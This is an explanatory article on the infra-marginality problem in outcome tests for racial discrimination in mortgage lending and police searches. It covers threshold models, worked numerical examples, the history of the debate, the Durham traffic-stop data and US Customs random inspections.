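# The infra-marginality problem in outcome tests for discrimination in lending and policing

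## Benchmark tests, outcome tests and decision thresholds

An outcome test is a statistical method for detecting discrimination in decisions such as whether to approve a loan or search a car. It compares how often those decisions succeed for different groups, such as how often Black and white borrowers repay or how often searches of Black and white drivers turn up contraband. The method has a well-known flaw called infra-marginality. A success rate averages over everyone a lender approved or an officer searched, but a double standard shows only in borderline cases, so the presence or absence of a gap in success rates doesn't reliably show whether there is a double standard.

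A bank regulator may hold thousands of loan files, and a state government may hold millions of records of police stops. These records contain the person's race, some facts about the case, the decision and sometimes the outcome, but rarely the lender's or officer's reasons. Anyone who wants to know whether a bank set a higher standard for Black applicants than for white applicants, or whether officers searched Black drivers on weaker suspicion, has to infer the standard from the pattern of decisions and outcomes.

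### Comparing decision rates

The simplest approach, the benchmark test, compares decision rates, the share of each group that a lender approves or that officers search. Analysts usually adjust for recorded differences, for example by comparing Black and white applicants with the same income and credit score, and treat any remaining gap as a sign of discrimination.

Benchmark tests can mislead when the data omit a factor that the lender used. Suppose a bank ignores race and approves every applicant who has six months of living costs in savings. Among applicants with the same income and credit score, 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have such savings. An analyst whose data omit savings would see a gap of 20 percentage points between applicants who look identical, and would wrongly attribute it to the bank's treatment of race. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The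 Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, treat this as omitted-variable bias, which arises when a factor behind the decision is missing from the data and differs between the groups. This bias can also hide discrimination. If Black applicants had more savings than white applicants, a bank could require more savings of them and still approve both groups at the same rate.

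Better records reduce the problem of omitted risk factors but do not eliminate it. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential data on US mortgage applications, in which minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and higher leverage. Recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Data from race-blind automated underwriting software then showed that even these files lacked relevant risk factors, which explained at least part of the remaining gap. Without the software data, an analyst could easily have attributed the whole remaining gap to discrimination.

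In policing, the analyst must also first decide which population to compare stops with. California requires its police to record every stop, along with the officer's perception of the person's race. The RIPA Board, a state advisory body on racial and identity profiling, reports in its *Annual Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) that people whom officers perceived as Black made up 12.09 percent of stops in 2024 but 5.31 percent of residents. Officers therefore stopped them about 128 percent more often than expected from their share of the population. But residents are only a rough stand-in for the people whom police could have stopped. The board acknowledges in a footnote to its *2027 Annual RIPA Report Stop Data Section Draft* (2026) that the data cannot distinguish one person stopped five times from five people stopped once, and that the location of a stop may be unrelated to where the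 person lives.

Researchers have tried closer substitutes. Some estimate who is on the road from the drivers who were not at fault in two-vehicle crashes. Others study stops made by radar, camera or aircraft, where an officer has less chance to pick drivers by race, or stops made after dark, when a driver's race is harder to see. Searches are easier to benchmark in one respect, because the records list everyone officers stopped and could have searched. But the records still mostly omit the officer's grounds for suspicion. For example, a database of stops may have no field for the nervous or evasive behaviour that prompted a search.

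### Becker's outcome test

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker argued that a person with a taste for discrimination "must act as if he were willing to pay something" to indulge it (quoted in Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2023, *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*). A prejudiced employer who turns away a productive worker, or a prejudiced lender who turns away a profitable borrower, loses money. Becker's encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* likewise measures the strength of a prejudice by the money or other resources that someone will forfeit to avoid dealing with a group. If prejudice costs money, an analyst may be able to detect it in financial records.

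Becker applied the outcome test to lending in his *Nobel Lecture* (1993). Studies of mortgage discrimination at the time were benchmark tests that compared rejection rates for minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds. Becker objected that they "do not use the correct procedure". He argued that the right question was whether banks earned more on loans to minorities than on loans to whites, taking account of defaults, other repayment experience and interest rates. A discriminating bank would accept a white applicant expected to yield only a marginal profit and reject a Black applicant with the same prospects, so its remaining Black borrowers would be the more profitable ones.

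Suppose a bank charges every borrower the same interest and expects to profit from lending to anyone who is at least 80 percent likely to repay. It has four white and four Black applicants, and in each group the chances of repayment are 82, 86, 92 and 96 percent. The bank approves all four white applicants but requires at least a 90 percent chance from Black applicants, so it approves only two of them. Its white borrowers have an average repayment chance of 89 percent and its Black borrowers 94 percent. The average is higher for Black borrowers because the bank rejected the two Black applicants with chances of 82 and 86 percent, even though it could have expected to profit from lending to them.

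The outcome test does not require a complete record of what the lender knew. Any unrecorded fact that makes a group of borrowers riskier should be reflected in their default rate, whereas in a benchmark test it would distort the comparison. This is a major advantage, and it explains why the method spread from lending to fields with sparser records.

In policing, finding contraband takes the place of profit. If officers search minority drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, a larger share of the searches of minority drivers will find nothing. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, therefore treats the share of searches that find something, often called the hit rate, as evidence of the average level of probable cause that police require before they search. In California in 2024, searches based on consent alone found evidence or contraband in 16.59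 percent of cases when officers perceived the person as Black and 24.16 percent when they perceived the person as white, according to the RIPA Board. By Becker's reasoning, officers were asking Black people for consent on weaker grounds. Consent searches are an imperfect case, though, because they depend on the person's agreement as well as the officer's suspicion.

The two tests can disagree. The RIPA Board's draft figures for 2025 show that officers searched 2.20 percent of the people they perceived as Middle Eastern or South Asian, the lowest rate for any group, and about 7.3 percent of those they perceived as white. Searches of Middle Eastern and South Asian people also had the lowest discovery rate, 22.21 percent against 29.48 percent for white people. The benchmark test suggests that officers were less willing to search Middle Eastern and South Asian people than white people, while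 the outcome test suggests that they were more willing. At most one of these readings can be right, and choosing between them requires a more exact definition of "standard".

### Success probabilities and thresholds

Most of the literature on outcome tests relies on a simple model of the decision. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, set it out in the following way. A person belongs to a group $G$. The decision maker knows some body of information $X$ about that person, which includes the group. For a police officer $X$ might cover age, criminal record and signs of nervousness, and for a lender it might cover income, savings and past debts. There is an outcome $Y$ that the decision maker cares about and cannot yet see: $Y = 1$ if a search would find contraband or if the applicant would repay, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. The success probability is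 the chance of the good outcome given everything the decision maker can see:

$$R = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

The decision maker acts, by searching the driver or approving the loan, when the success probability reaches a threshold $t_g$, which may depend on the group $g$:

$$D = 1 \text{ if } R \ge t_g, \quad \text{and } D = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In this model, discrimination means that the thresholds differ between groups. The bank in the example above used thresholds of 0.8 for white applicants and 0.9 for Black applicants. Whether every such difference counts as discrimination legally or morally is disputed.

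Five quantities describe how the model works out for a whole group.

| Quantity | Meaning | Symbols | Can an analyst read it from the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Lowest success probability at which the decision maker acts | $t_g$ | No |
| Risk distribution | How success probabilities are spread within the group | $f_g(r)$, the density of $R$ in group $g$ | No |
| Base rate | Share of the whole group who carry contraband or would repay | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid G=g)$ | No |
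| Decision rate | Share of the group that the decision maker searches or approves | $\Pr(D=1 \mid G=g)$ | Yes |
| Success rate | Share of searches that find contraband, or of loans that borrowers repay | $\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=g)$ | Yes |

The base rate is out of reach because nobody learns what an unsearched car contained or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The threshold and the risk distribution exist only as features of the decision maker's judgement and of the people judged. Together, however, they fix both of the rates that the analyst does see. The decision rate is the part of the risk distribution that lies at or above the threshold:

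$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=g) = \int_{t_g}^{1} f_g(r)\,dr$$

The success rate is the average success probability within that part:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=g) = \frac{\int_{t_g}^{1} r\,f_g(r)\,dr}{\int_{t_g}^{1} f_g(r)\,dr}$$

The second formula holds because $R$ is a true probability. Among drivers with a success probability of 30 percent, 30 percent carry contraband, so the average probability among searched drivers is the share of searches that succeed. The average over the whole group is the base rate.

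In a hypothetical group of 1,000 stopped drivers, 500 have a 5 percent chance of carrying contraband, 300 have a 20 percent chance and 200 have a 60 percent chance. The base rate is 20.5 percent, since 25, 60 and 120 of the drivers in these groups carry contraband. Officers with a search threshold of 10 percent search 500 drivers and find contraband on 180, so the decision rate is 50 percent and the success rate is 36 percent. If they raise the threshold to 30 percent, they search only the 200 most suspicious drivers and find contraband on 120, so the decision rate falls to 20 percent and the success rate rises to 60 percent, while the base rate stays the same.

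Suppose two groups of drivers both have this risk distribution, and officers apply the 10 percent threshold to one group and the 30 percent threshold to the other. The group with the lower threshold is searched more often and has a lower success rate, so both tests correctly identify it as the group that officers treat worse. Real data are harder to interpret because groups seldom have the same risk distribution, and the search rate and success rate each depend on the distribution as well as the threshold.

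Whether a higher or lower threshold disadvantages a group depends on the decision. Applicants want loans, so a higher threshold hurts them because the bank rejects people it would have approved had they belonged to the other group. Drivers want to avoid searches, so a lower threshold hurts them because officers search people they would have let go had they belonged to the other group. An outcome test therefore points to discrimination against the group with the higher success rate in lending and against the group with the lower success rate in policing.

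In the model, each decision maker has a single threshold per group, and Canay and colleagues stress how much the validity of outcome tests depends on this assumption. In the version of the model that makes outcome tests logically valid, the threshold may vary between decision makers and between the groups under study, but not with anything else the analyst cannot see. An officer who searches on slight suspicion of a gun but only on strong suspicion of marijuana violates that condition if the records do not distinguish the two. The model also evaluates every decision using the true probability of success, even if the decision maker misjudged it.

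### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists separate two reasons for treating groups differently. In taste-based discrimination, which Becker studied, the decision maker dislikes a group and holds it to a different standard, giving up some profits or successful searches as a result. In statistical discrimination, a theory from Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), the decision maker need not dislike anyone, but uses group membership as evidence about the individual. In the model, taste affects the threshold $t_g$ and statistical inference affects the success probability $R$. An officer who counts a driver's race as a reason for suspicion, and then searches everyone whose probability reaches 10 percent, has the same threshold for all drivers. That officer gives up no successful searches, so there is no loss for an outcome test to detect. The practice may still be illegal.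 Simoiu and colleagues note that officers may not use race in search decisions except in narrow circumstances, such as when they act on a specific and reliable description of a suspect. Outcome tests were designed to find taste-based discrimination, and Ayres lists their weakness at detecting statistical discrimination among their main limitations.

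## Why groups judged by the same threshold can have different success rates

The outcome test can give the wrong answer even about taste-based discrimination. The test worked for the bank with thresholds of 80 and 90 percent because the bank's white and Black applicants had the same four repayment chances. When two groups have different risk distributions, a gap in their success rates reflects that difference as well as any double standard.

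The success rate, which is the average success probability above the threshold $t$, splits into two parts:

$$E[R \mid R \ge t] = t + E[R - t \mid R \ge t]$$

The second part, which can be called the group's average surplus, is the average distance between the threshold and the people selected. A marginal case has a surplus of zero. Economists call the people further up infra-marginal, meaning inside the margin, because a slightly stricter threshold would not have changed the decision about them. If $s$ stands for the average surplus, the gap in success rates between groups A and B is

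$$(t_A - t_B) + (s_A - s_B)$$

Discrimination in Becker's sense means applying different thresholds to different groups, but an outcome test measures the whole gap in success rates, which also depends on how risk is distributed within each group. This dependence is the infra-marginality problem. Differences in the risk distributions can produce a gap when the thresholds are the same, and they can cancel or reverse the gap that different thresholds would have produced.

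### A false alarm and a false clearance

Simoiu and colleagues give an example with two types of driver within each race, whom officers can easily tell apart. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers ignore race and search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. Their searches succeed 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent of the time for Black drivers. An analyst using the outcome test would wrongly infer that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. The whole gap comes from the surplus above the threshold, which is 65 percentage points for white drivers and 40 for Black drivers.

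The hit rates in this example don't depend on how common each type is. Suppose 2 percent of white drivers and 10 percent of Black drivers are high-risk. Then about 2.5 percent of all white drivers and 5.9 percent of all Black drivers carry contraband, yet the hit rates are still 75 and 50 percent. So a higher hit rate doesn't show that a group carries contraband more often, either.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) describes a lending example. Each white applicant has either a 95 or a 50 percent chance of repaying, each Black applicant has either a 99 or a 50 percent chance, and the bank approves everyone at 90 percent or above. Black borrowers repay 99 percent of the time and white borrowers 95 percent, so the bank appears to hold Black applicants to a higher standard even though it applies the same threshold to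 both groups.

The same flaw can hide a real double standard. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, with these chances of repayment:

| Chance of repayment | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 40 | 20 |
| 86 percent | 0 | 40 |
| 82 percent | 40 | 20 |
| 60 percent | 20 | 20 |

With a common threshold of 80 percent, the bank approves 80 applicants from each group. In group A, it can expect 72 of them to repay (39.2 of those with a 98 percent chance of repaying and 32.8 of those with an 82 percent chance), a repayment rate of 90 percent. In group B, it can expect 70.4 to repay, a rate of 88 percent. By Becker's reasoning, the lower rate means that the bank was more lenient with group B, even though it applied the same threshold to both groups.

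Suppose the bank raises the threshold to 84 percent for group B alone. It turns away the 20 applicants in group B who have an 82 percent chance of repaying, but still lends to 40 people in group A with the same chance. Group B's 60 remaining borrowers include 20 at 98 percent and 40 at 86 percent, so 54 of them, or 90 percent, should repay. The two groups now have the same repayment rate, so an outcome test would show no discrimination even though the bank has begun to discriminate. The rates match because group B's threshold is 4 points higher than group A's and its average surplus is 4 points lower (6 against 10).

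### When the average equals the margin

The gap in success rates equals the gap in thresholds when both groups have the same average surplus. This happens, for example, when everyone selected is a marginal case, so that the surplus is zero. John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd (2001) built an economic model of police searches with this property. Drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of searching. If one type of driver were more likely to carry contraband, officers would concentrate on that type, and those drivers would respond by carrying less. The adjustment ends when all the drivers whom officers search are equally likely to be carrying contraband. The hit rate then equals the threshold, and the simple outcome test works.

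As Simoiu and colleagues report, Engel and Tillyer (2008) objected that the model treats drivers and officers as rational actors and assumes that every driver knows exactly how likely a search is. In the example of the two types of driver, those with a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband would have to notice that officers always search them and respond by changing their habits. Gaebler and Goel add that critics have found the model's key assumption inconsistent with empirical evidence.

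The average outcome can also equal the outcome at the margin when a decision is a matter of degree. A judge who can set bail at any amount can adjust it until each defendant's chance of fleeing matches the level the judge will tolerate, which puts every defendant at the margin. Canay and colleagues list a 1994 study by Ayres and Joel Waldfogel among the outcome tests for such decisions. Searches, however, are all-or-nothing decisions, as are loans if the bank charges every borrower the same rate.

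Where the surplus isn't zero, it has to be equal in the two groups for their success rates to match. *Defaults, Denials, and Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (Tootell, 1993) states a stricter condition: with one threshold for everyone, average default rates match if and only if the accepted applicants in both groups have the same distribution of creditworthiness. Identical distributions are sufficient but not necessary, because a group of borrowers who all have a 90 percent chance of repaying has the same repayment rate as a group split evenly between 82 and 98 percent. Still, such a match would be a coincidence, and an analyst who sees only the repayment rates couldn't recognise it.

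Researchers with more detailed records can reduce the gap between each group's average success rate and the threshold, instead of assuming that the gap is equal across groups. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of decisions to accept or reject academic papers, compares only the papers that reviewers scored closest to the acceptance threshold. These are the closest to marginal decisions in the record, though the chance of acceptance still varies among them. Police records seldom contain a comparable score.

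### How the mean, the spread and the tail affect the comparison

Groups judged by the same threshold can have different success rates because their average risk differs. Gaebler and Goel consider two hypothetical groups of loan applicants whose chances of repayment are similarly spread but higher on average in one group. With a uniform threshold of 50 percent, borrowers in the higher group repay 71 percent of the time and those in the lower group 64 percent. The outcome test therefore wrongly suggests that the more creditworthy group faces a stricter standard. In policing, searches of a group that carries contraband less often tend to find less, which can lead to the mistaken inference that officers apply a lower threshold to that group.

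A difference in average risk can hide discrimination too. Ferguson and Peters (1995), in *What Constitutes Evidence of Discrimination in Lending?*, used a simple model of a bank whose minority applicants are less creditworthy on average to show that a uniform credit policy cannot produce both a higher denial rate for minority applicants and equal default rates. In this model, equal default rates combined with a higher minority denial rate are therefore a sign of discrimination, although many people had read equal default rates as a sign that there was none.

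The spread of a group's risk distribution often matters more than its mean. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the average quality of the people who pass a common bar when quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the decision maker can measure quality without error, the formula reduces to

$$\mu + \sigma\, h(z), \qquad z = \frac{t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad h(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)}$$

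Here $\mu$ is the group's mean, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation (a measure of spread), $t$ is the bar, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. Suppose that three groups face a bar of 60 on some quality score:

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Share above the bar | Average score above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 10 | 16 percent | 65.3 |
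| Higher mean | 55 | 10 | 31 percent | 66.4 |
| Wider spread | 50 | 20 | 31 percent | 72.8 |

Raising the mean by 5 points almost doubles the share of people who pass, but it raises the average score of those who pass by only about 1 point, because many of the people who newly pass are just above the threshold. Doubling the standard deviation instead lets the same larger share pass and raises their average by more than 7 points. The group with the wider spread therefore has a much higher success rate than the group with the higher mean, so a lower mean doesn't guarantee a lower success rate. Success probabilities can't be exactly normal because they are limited to between 0 and 1, but bell-shaped distributions that stay well inside those limits behave in much the same way.

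In the threshold model, the spread of a group's success probabilities measures how well the decision maker can tell its members apart. An officer with no useful information about a group's drivers would assign them all the group's base rate. Better information moves the probabilities for guilty drivers towards 1 and those for innocent drivers towards 0. Simoiu and colleagues offer two reasons why officers might find one group harder to judge. Innocent minority drivers who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty ones, or one group may have more practice at hiding contraband. In either case the group's distribution narrows, and a uniform threshold usually yields a lower hit rate for it, which looks like bias against the group to an analyst using the outcome test. Under the first explanation, past discrimination could make officers appear to apply a double standard even after they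 had stopped doing so.

A group's success rate depends on the shape of its distribution above the threshold, which the mean and spread don't fully describe. The rate is lower when many people are just above the threshold and higher when many are far above it. In the lending example, half of group A's borrowers under the common threshold have a 98 percent chance of repaying, compared with a quarter of group B's. People below the threshold don't affect the success rate. If group B's 20 rejected applicants had a 10 percent chance of repaying instead of 60 percent, the group's base rate would fall from 82.4 to 72.4 percent, but the repayment rate on its loans would still be 88 percent.

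### From mortgage lending to police searches

Economists studying lending noticed the flaw in outcome tests long before it became a standard concern in research on policing. Peterson (1981), in *An Investigation of Sex Discrimination in Commercial Banks' Direct Consumer Lending*, developed a model of prejudice in credit markets, tested it on 30,000 consumer loans and found no systematic discrimination by sex. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, names Peterson as the first to argue that loan performance could reveal discrimination by lenders. Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*, cite Peterson's article for the point that average performance can mislead when groups differ in their expected returns.

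The warning had little effect on the public debate in 1993, when Becker in *Business Week* and Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer in *Forbes* disputed claims of discrimination in mortgage lending by pointing out that minority borrowers did not default less often than white borrowers. Berkovec and colleagues observe that such commentaries implicitly assumed that minority and majority borrowers had identical risk distributions.

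Within the year, the economists John Yinger, Galster and Tootell each replied that a prejudiced lender's marginal minority borrower would be safer than its marginal white borrower, but that this did not determine which group would default more on average. Tootell sketched a case in which accepted minority loans cluster near the threshold while white loans spread evenly above it, so that minority borrowers default more often under a single standard. He also ranked a set of Boston mortgage applications by expected probability of default and found a much larger proportion of the minority applications at the less creditworthy end. He called the problem with average default rates "fairly well known in the literature", which suggests that the commentators had overlooked an established objection.

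Galster later illustrated the masking effect with invented credit scores. A prejudiced lender requires a score of 60 from white applicants and 65 from minority applicants for a conventional loan. The minority applicants who pass have scores of 71 and 81, an average of 76, while the white applicants who pass have scores of 74, 84 and 94, an average of 84. The minority borrowers therefore look riskier even though they were held to a higher standard. Tootell (1996), in *Can Studies of Application Denials and Mortgage Defaults Uncover Taste-Based Discrimination?*, stated more generally that a group held to a higher standard may default more often than the other group, less often or equally often, depending on how creditworthiness is distributed in each group.

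By then the dispute over mortgages had moved on to more elaborate comparisons that adjusted for borrowers' characteristics, but police researchers were starting to compare raw hit rates. Ayres described the problem with these comparisons in 2002 under the name "infra-marginality". Ayres explained that a lower average success rate in searches of minority drivers does not prove that officers had a lower threshold for searching them. Simoiu and colleagues credit this article with the first detailed discussion of the problem, which is fair for policing, although Tootell had worked through the same logic for mortgages nine years earlier. Ayres still concluded that outcome tests can provide credible evidence of racial profiling, especially alongside more traditional evidence that police decisions have an unjustified disparate impact on minorities.

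## How different thresholds can produce the same observed rates

An analyst cannot determine a decision maker's threshold from the success rate and the decision rate alone, because many combinations of threshold and risk distribution produce the same pair of rates. Police and loan records contain both rates, and the decision rate takes into account the people whom the decision maker turned away or let go, whom the success rate leaves out. The formulas given earlier calculate the two rates from a threshold and a risk distribution, but the analyst has to solve the inverse problem of finding the threshold from the rates.

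### Two numbers and three unknowns

A risk distribution can have any shape, so analysts usually simplify it. Simoiu and colleagues describe each group with a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

$$f(r) = \frac{r^{\alpha-1}(1-r)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that determine the shape, and $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. Two other numbers describe the same curve more intuitively:

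$$\phi = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \lambda = \alpha + \beta$$

The mean $\phi$ is the group's base rate. (This $\phi$ is unrelated to the normal density in the previous section.) For a given mean, a larger total count $\lambda$ produces a smaller spread, because the variance is $\phi(1-\phi)/(\lambda+1)$. A group with a mean of 35 percent has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points if the total count is 29, and about 18 points if it is 6.

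Including the threshold $t$, each group has three unknowns, but the records contain only the search rate $s = \Pr(R \ge t)$ and the hit rate $h = E[R \mid R \ge t]$.

Two observed rates are too few to determine the three unknowns $\phi$, $\lambda$ and $t$. An analyst can pick a threshold below the hit rate and then adjust the mean and the spread until both rates match the observed values. The solutions form a curve in the space of the three unknowns, so the threshold isn't identified. Comparing more groups doesn't help by itself, since each new group adds two rates and three unknowns.

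### Two scenarios with the same data

Simoiu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical groups of stopped drivers, red and blue. They give two scenarios, with these beta curves and thresholds:

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Red drivers: $\alpha$, $\beta$ | 10.2, 18.8 | 10.8, 19.8 |
| Red drivers: base rate | 35 percent | 35 percent |
| Red drivers: threshold | 30 percent | 30 percent |
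| Red drivers: search rate, hit rate | 71 percent, 39 percent | 71 percent, 39 percent |
| Blue drivers: $\alpha$, $\beta$ | 10.3, 16.2 | 2.1, 4.1 |
| Blue drivers: base rate | 39 percent | 34 percent |
| Blue drivers: threshold | 35 percent | 25 percent |
| Blue drivers: search rate, hit rate | 64 percent, 44 percent | 64 percent, 44 percent |

In both scenarios officers search red drivers more often and find contraband on them less often, so the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate discrimination against red drivers. That is correct in the first scenario, where officers search red drivers if the chance of finding contraband is at least 30 percent, but search blue drivers only if it is at least 35 percent. In the second scenario officers discriminate against blue drivers, whom they search on weaker suspicion, at a threshold of 25 percent. An analyst with a complete record of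 stops and searches could not tell the two scenarios apart.

The switch comes from the blue curve, whose standard deviation is about 18 percentage points in the second scenario and 9 in the first. As in the earlier bell-curve example, the wider spread keeps the hit rate up. It also makes more blue drivers clearly innocent, which keeps the search rate down even at the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues stress that the second scenario is not pathological. Agreement between the two tests isn't enough to settle whether there is discrimination, unless the risk distributions satisfy a further condition, such as the monotone likelihood ratio property that Gaebler and Goel use.

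The blue curves from the two scenarios belong to a larger set of solutions to the same equations. Each row of the next table is one solution, with a search rate of about 64 percent and a hit rate of about 44 percent. The middle rows are the two blue curves, and the outer rows are others.

| Threshold | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Base rate | Total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.48 | 1.14 | 30 percent | 1.6 |
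| 25 percent | 2.1 | 4.1 | 34 percent | 6.2 |
| 35 percent | 10.3 | 16.2 | 39 percent | 26.5 |
| 40 percent | 57 | 80.1 | 42 percent | 137 |

In the scenario where blue drivers have a 10 percent threshold, many of them have almost no chance of carrying contraband, and the chances for the rest vary widely. In the scenario where their threshold is 40 percent, nearly all of them have a chance of carrying contraband close to 42 percent. Red drivers have a 30 percent threshold in both scenarios, so the first two rows show discrimination against blue drivers and the last two show discrimination against red drivers.

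The same problem arises with risk distributions other than the beta. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) derives another family from a model in which officers observe a signal from each driver. The signal follows a bell curve for innocent drivers and the same curve shifted up by $\delta$ for guilty drivers. The officer converts the signal into a probability of guilt. The resulting risk distribution depends on the base rate and on $\delta$, which measures how easily officers can tell guilty drivers from innocent ones. The threshold is a third unknown, and there are again only two observed rates.

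### Limits that hold for any shape

The threshold can't exceed the hit rate, whatever the shape of the risk distribution. The hit rate is the threshold plus the average amount by which the risk of the people searched exceeds the threshold, and that amount can't be negative.

A lower limit requires the base rate. Let $m$ be the share of unsearched drivers who carry contraband. The base rate combines the drivers whom officers searched with those they didn't:

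$$\phi = s\,h + (1-s)\,m$$

Every unsearched driver has a success probability below $t$, so $m$ must be below $t$ too. Solving for $m$ gives the lower limit, and the two limits together are

$$\frac{\phi - s\,h}{1-s} \le t \le h$$

The threshold lies between the average risk of the people officers let go and the average risk of the people they searched.

For the blue drivers, the upper limit on the threshold is 44 percent in both scenarios. The lower limit, calculated from the unrounded rates, is about 29 percent in the first scenario, where the base rate is 39 percent, and about 16 percent in the second, where it is 34 percent. The true thresholds of 35 and 25 percent fall inside these ranges. Knowing the base rate would rule out a threshold of 25 percent in the first scenario but not one of 35 percent in the second. Without the base rate, $m$ could be zero and the threshold could be anywhere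 from zero to 44 percent.

Tightening these limits on the threshold requires an assumption about the shape of the risk distribution. If every searched driver has a 44 percent chance of carrying contraband and every unsearched driver has a 16 percent chance, any threshold between 16 and 44 percent would lead officers to search the same people.

If the analyst knows only the search and hit rates, a single threshold below both hit rates can always explain the data for both groups. Red and blue drivers, for example, could both have had a threshold of 20 percent. Even if the analyst also knows the base rates, the limits on the thresholds prove a double standard only when the two groups' ranges don't overlap. This happens only if one group's hit rate is lower than the hit rate would have been among the other group's unsearched members. In the first scenario, the range is about 25 to 39 percent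 for red drivers and 29 to 44 percent for blue drivers, so the limits can't show that officers treat red drivers worse, even though they do.

A known base rate narrows down the thresholds much more if the analyst also assumes that risk has a smooth distribution. With the beta family, this leaves two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives the true thresholds for blue drivers, 35 and 25 percent. The family that Pierson and colleagues use gives about 35 and 24 percent from the same rates. The choice of family hardly matters in this example, but an error of five percentage points in the base rate moves the answer by ten. Real distributions may not be so smooth, particularly if a group contains a few distinct types of driver.

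*An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice* (Marx, 2022) illustrates the problem with a graph that has the share of drivers searched on the horizontal axis and the share of all drivers found with contraband on the vertical axis. As officers lower their threshold, they move along a curve that rises more and more slowly, because each additional driver searched is less likely to be carrying contraband. The slope of the curve at any point equals the threshold there. Search records show a police force's point on the curve, but not the slope. A line from the origin to that point has slope $h$, and a line from the point to the end of the curve, where officers search everyone, has slope $m$. The slope of the curve at the point must lie between $h$ and $m$.

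### Missing cases in Durham's traffic stops

Meyer and Gonzalez (2024), in *Detecting Bias in Traffic Searches*, approach the same gap through a table with rows for searched and unsearched drivers and columns for those with and without contraband. Police records contain both counts for the first row but only the total for the second, so the number of unsearched drivers who carried contraband would complete the table.

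In Durham, North Carolina, between 2001 and 2015, police made 326,024 traffic stops, searched 21,706 drivers and found contraband on 5,632. Meyer and Gonzalez assume only that officers did no worse than chance at choosing whom to search, so that unsearched drivers were no more likely to carry contraband than searched ones. The threshold model also implies this ($m \le h$). Under this assumption, officers missed at most 78,960 carriers, so the base rate of carrying contraband was between 1.7 and 26 percent.

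Officers searched 8.5 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 3.6 percent of the white drivers, and they found contraband in 27 percent of the searches of each group, so the outcome test would find no discrimination. Meyer and Gonzalez instead compare false alarm rates, the share of drivers without contraband whom officers searched. However many unsearched drivers carried contraband, that rate was at least 6.3 percent for Black drivers and at most 3.6 percent for white drivers. Meyer and Gonzalez also found that the rate was higher for Black drivers in 10 of 14 state police forces under every feasible assumption about the missing numbers, and they interpret this as a difference in thresholds.

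The false alarm result shows who bears the burden of fruitless searches, but it doesn't establish that officers applied different thresholds. Suppose that every driver whom Durham officers searched had a 27 percent chance of carrying contraband, that every other driver had a 1 percent chance, and that officers applied a 10 percent threshold to everyone. Those assumptions would reproduce the recorded search and hit rates for both races. Officers would still have searched 6.4 percent of innocent Black drivers and 2.7 percent of innocent white drivers, because a larger share of the Black drivers they stopped would have had the 27 percent chance. Thresholds of 5 percent for Black drivers and 20 percent for white drivers would fit the records equally well.

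### Random searches and random loans

The most direct way to learn a base rate is to search people at random, as the US Customs Service did with travellers entering the country. The programme began in 1995 and sampled about 12,000 passengers a year at each large airport and land border crossing, according to *Customs and INS* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Customs used these random inspections to estimate the total number of violations, which it compared with the number found by its ordinary, targeted inspections. For the 2000 fiscal year, it estimated that it had caught 20.4 percent of serious violations at airports and 15.3 percent at land borders, and that targeted inspections at airports were 15.6 times more effective than random ones.

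If "effective" refers to the hit rate, these figures imply that Customs targeted about 1.3 percent of air passengers and that its threshold was somewhere between 0.8 and 15.6 times the base rate. The range is wide because Customs targeted so few people. The average risk of those targeted was far above everyone else's, and the threshold could have been anywhere between the two averages. Knowing the base rate narrows the range most when officers search a large share of the group.

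Random selection is also hard to carry out properly. GAO found that the programme left out pedestrians and bus passengers at the San Ysidro crossing near San Diego, who made up about a third of the travellers there. An inspector at Los Angeles airport watched two lines of passengers but always picked from the same one. Some inspections were too brief to be thorough. GAO concluded that the resulting estimates might not be reliable.

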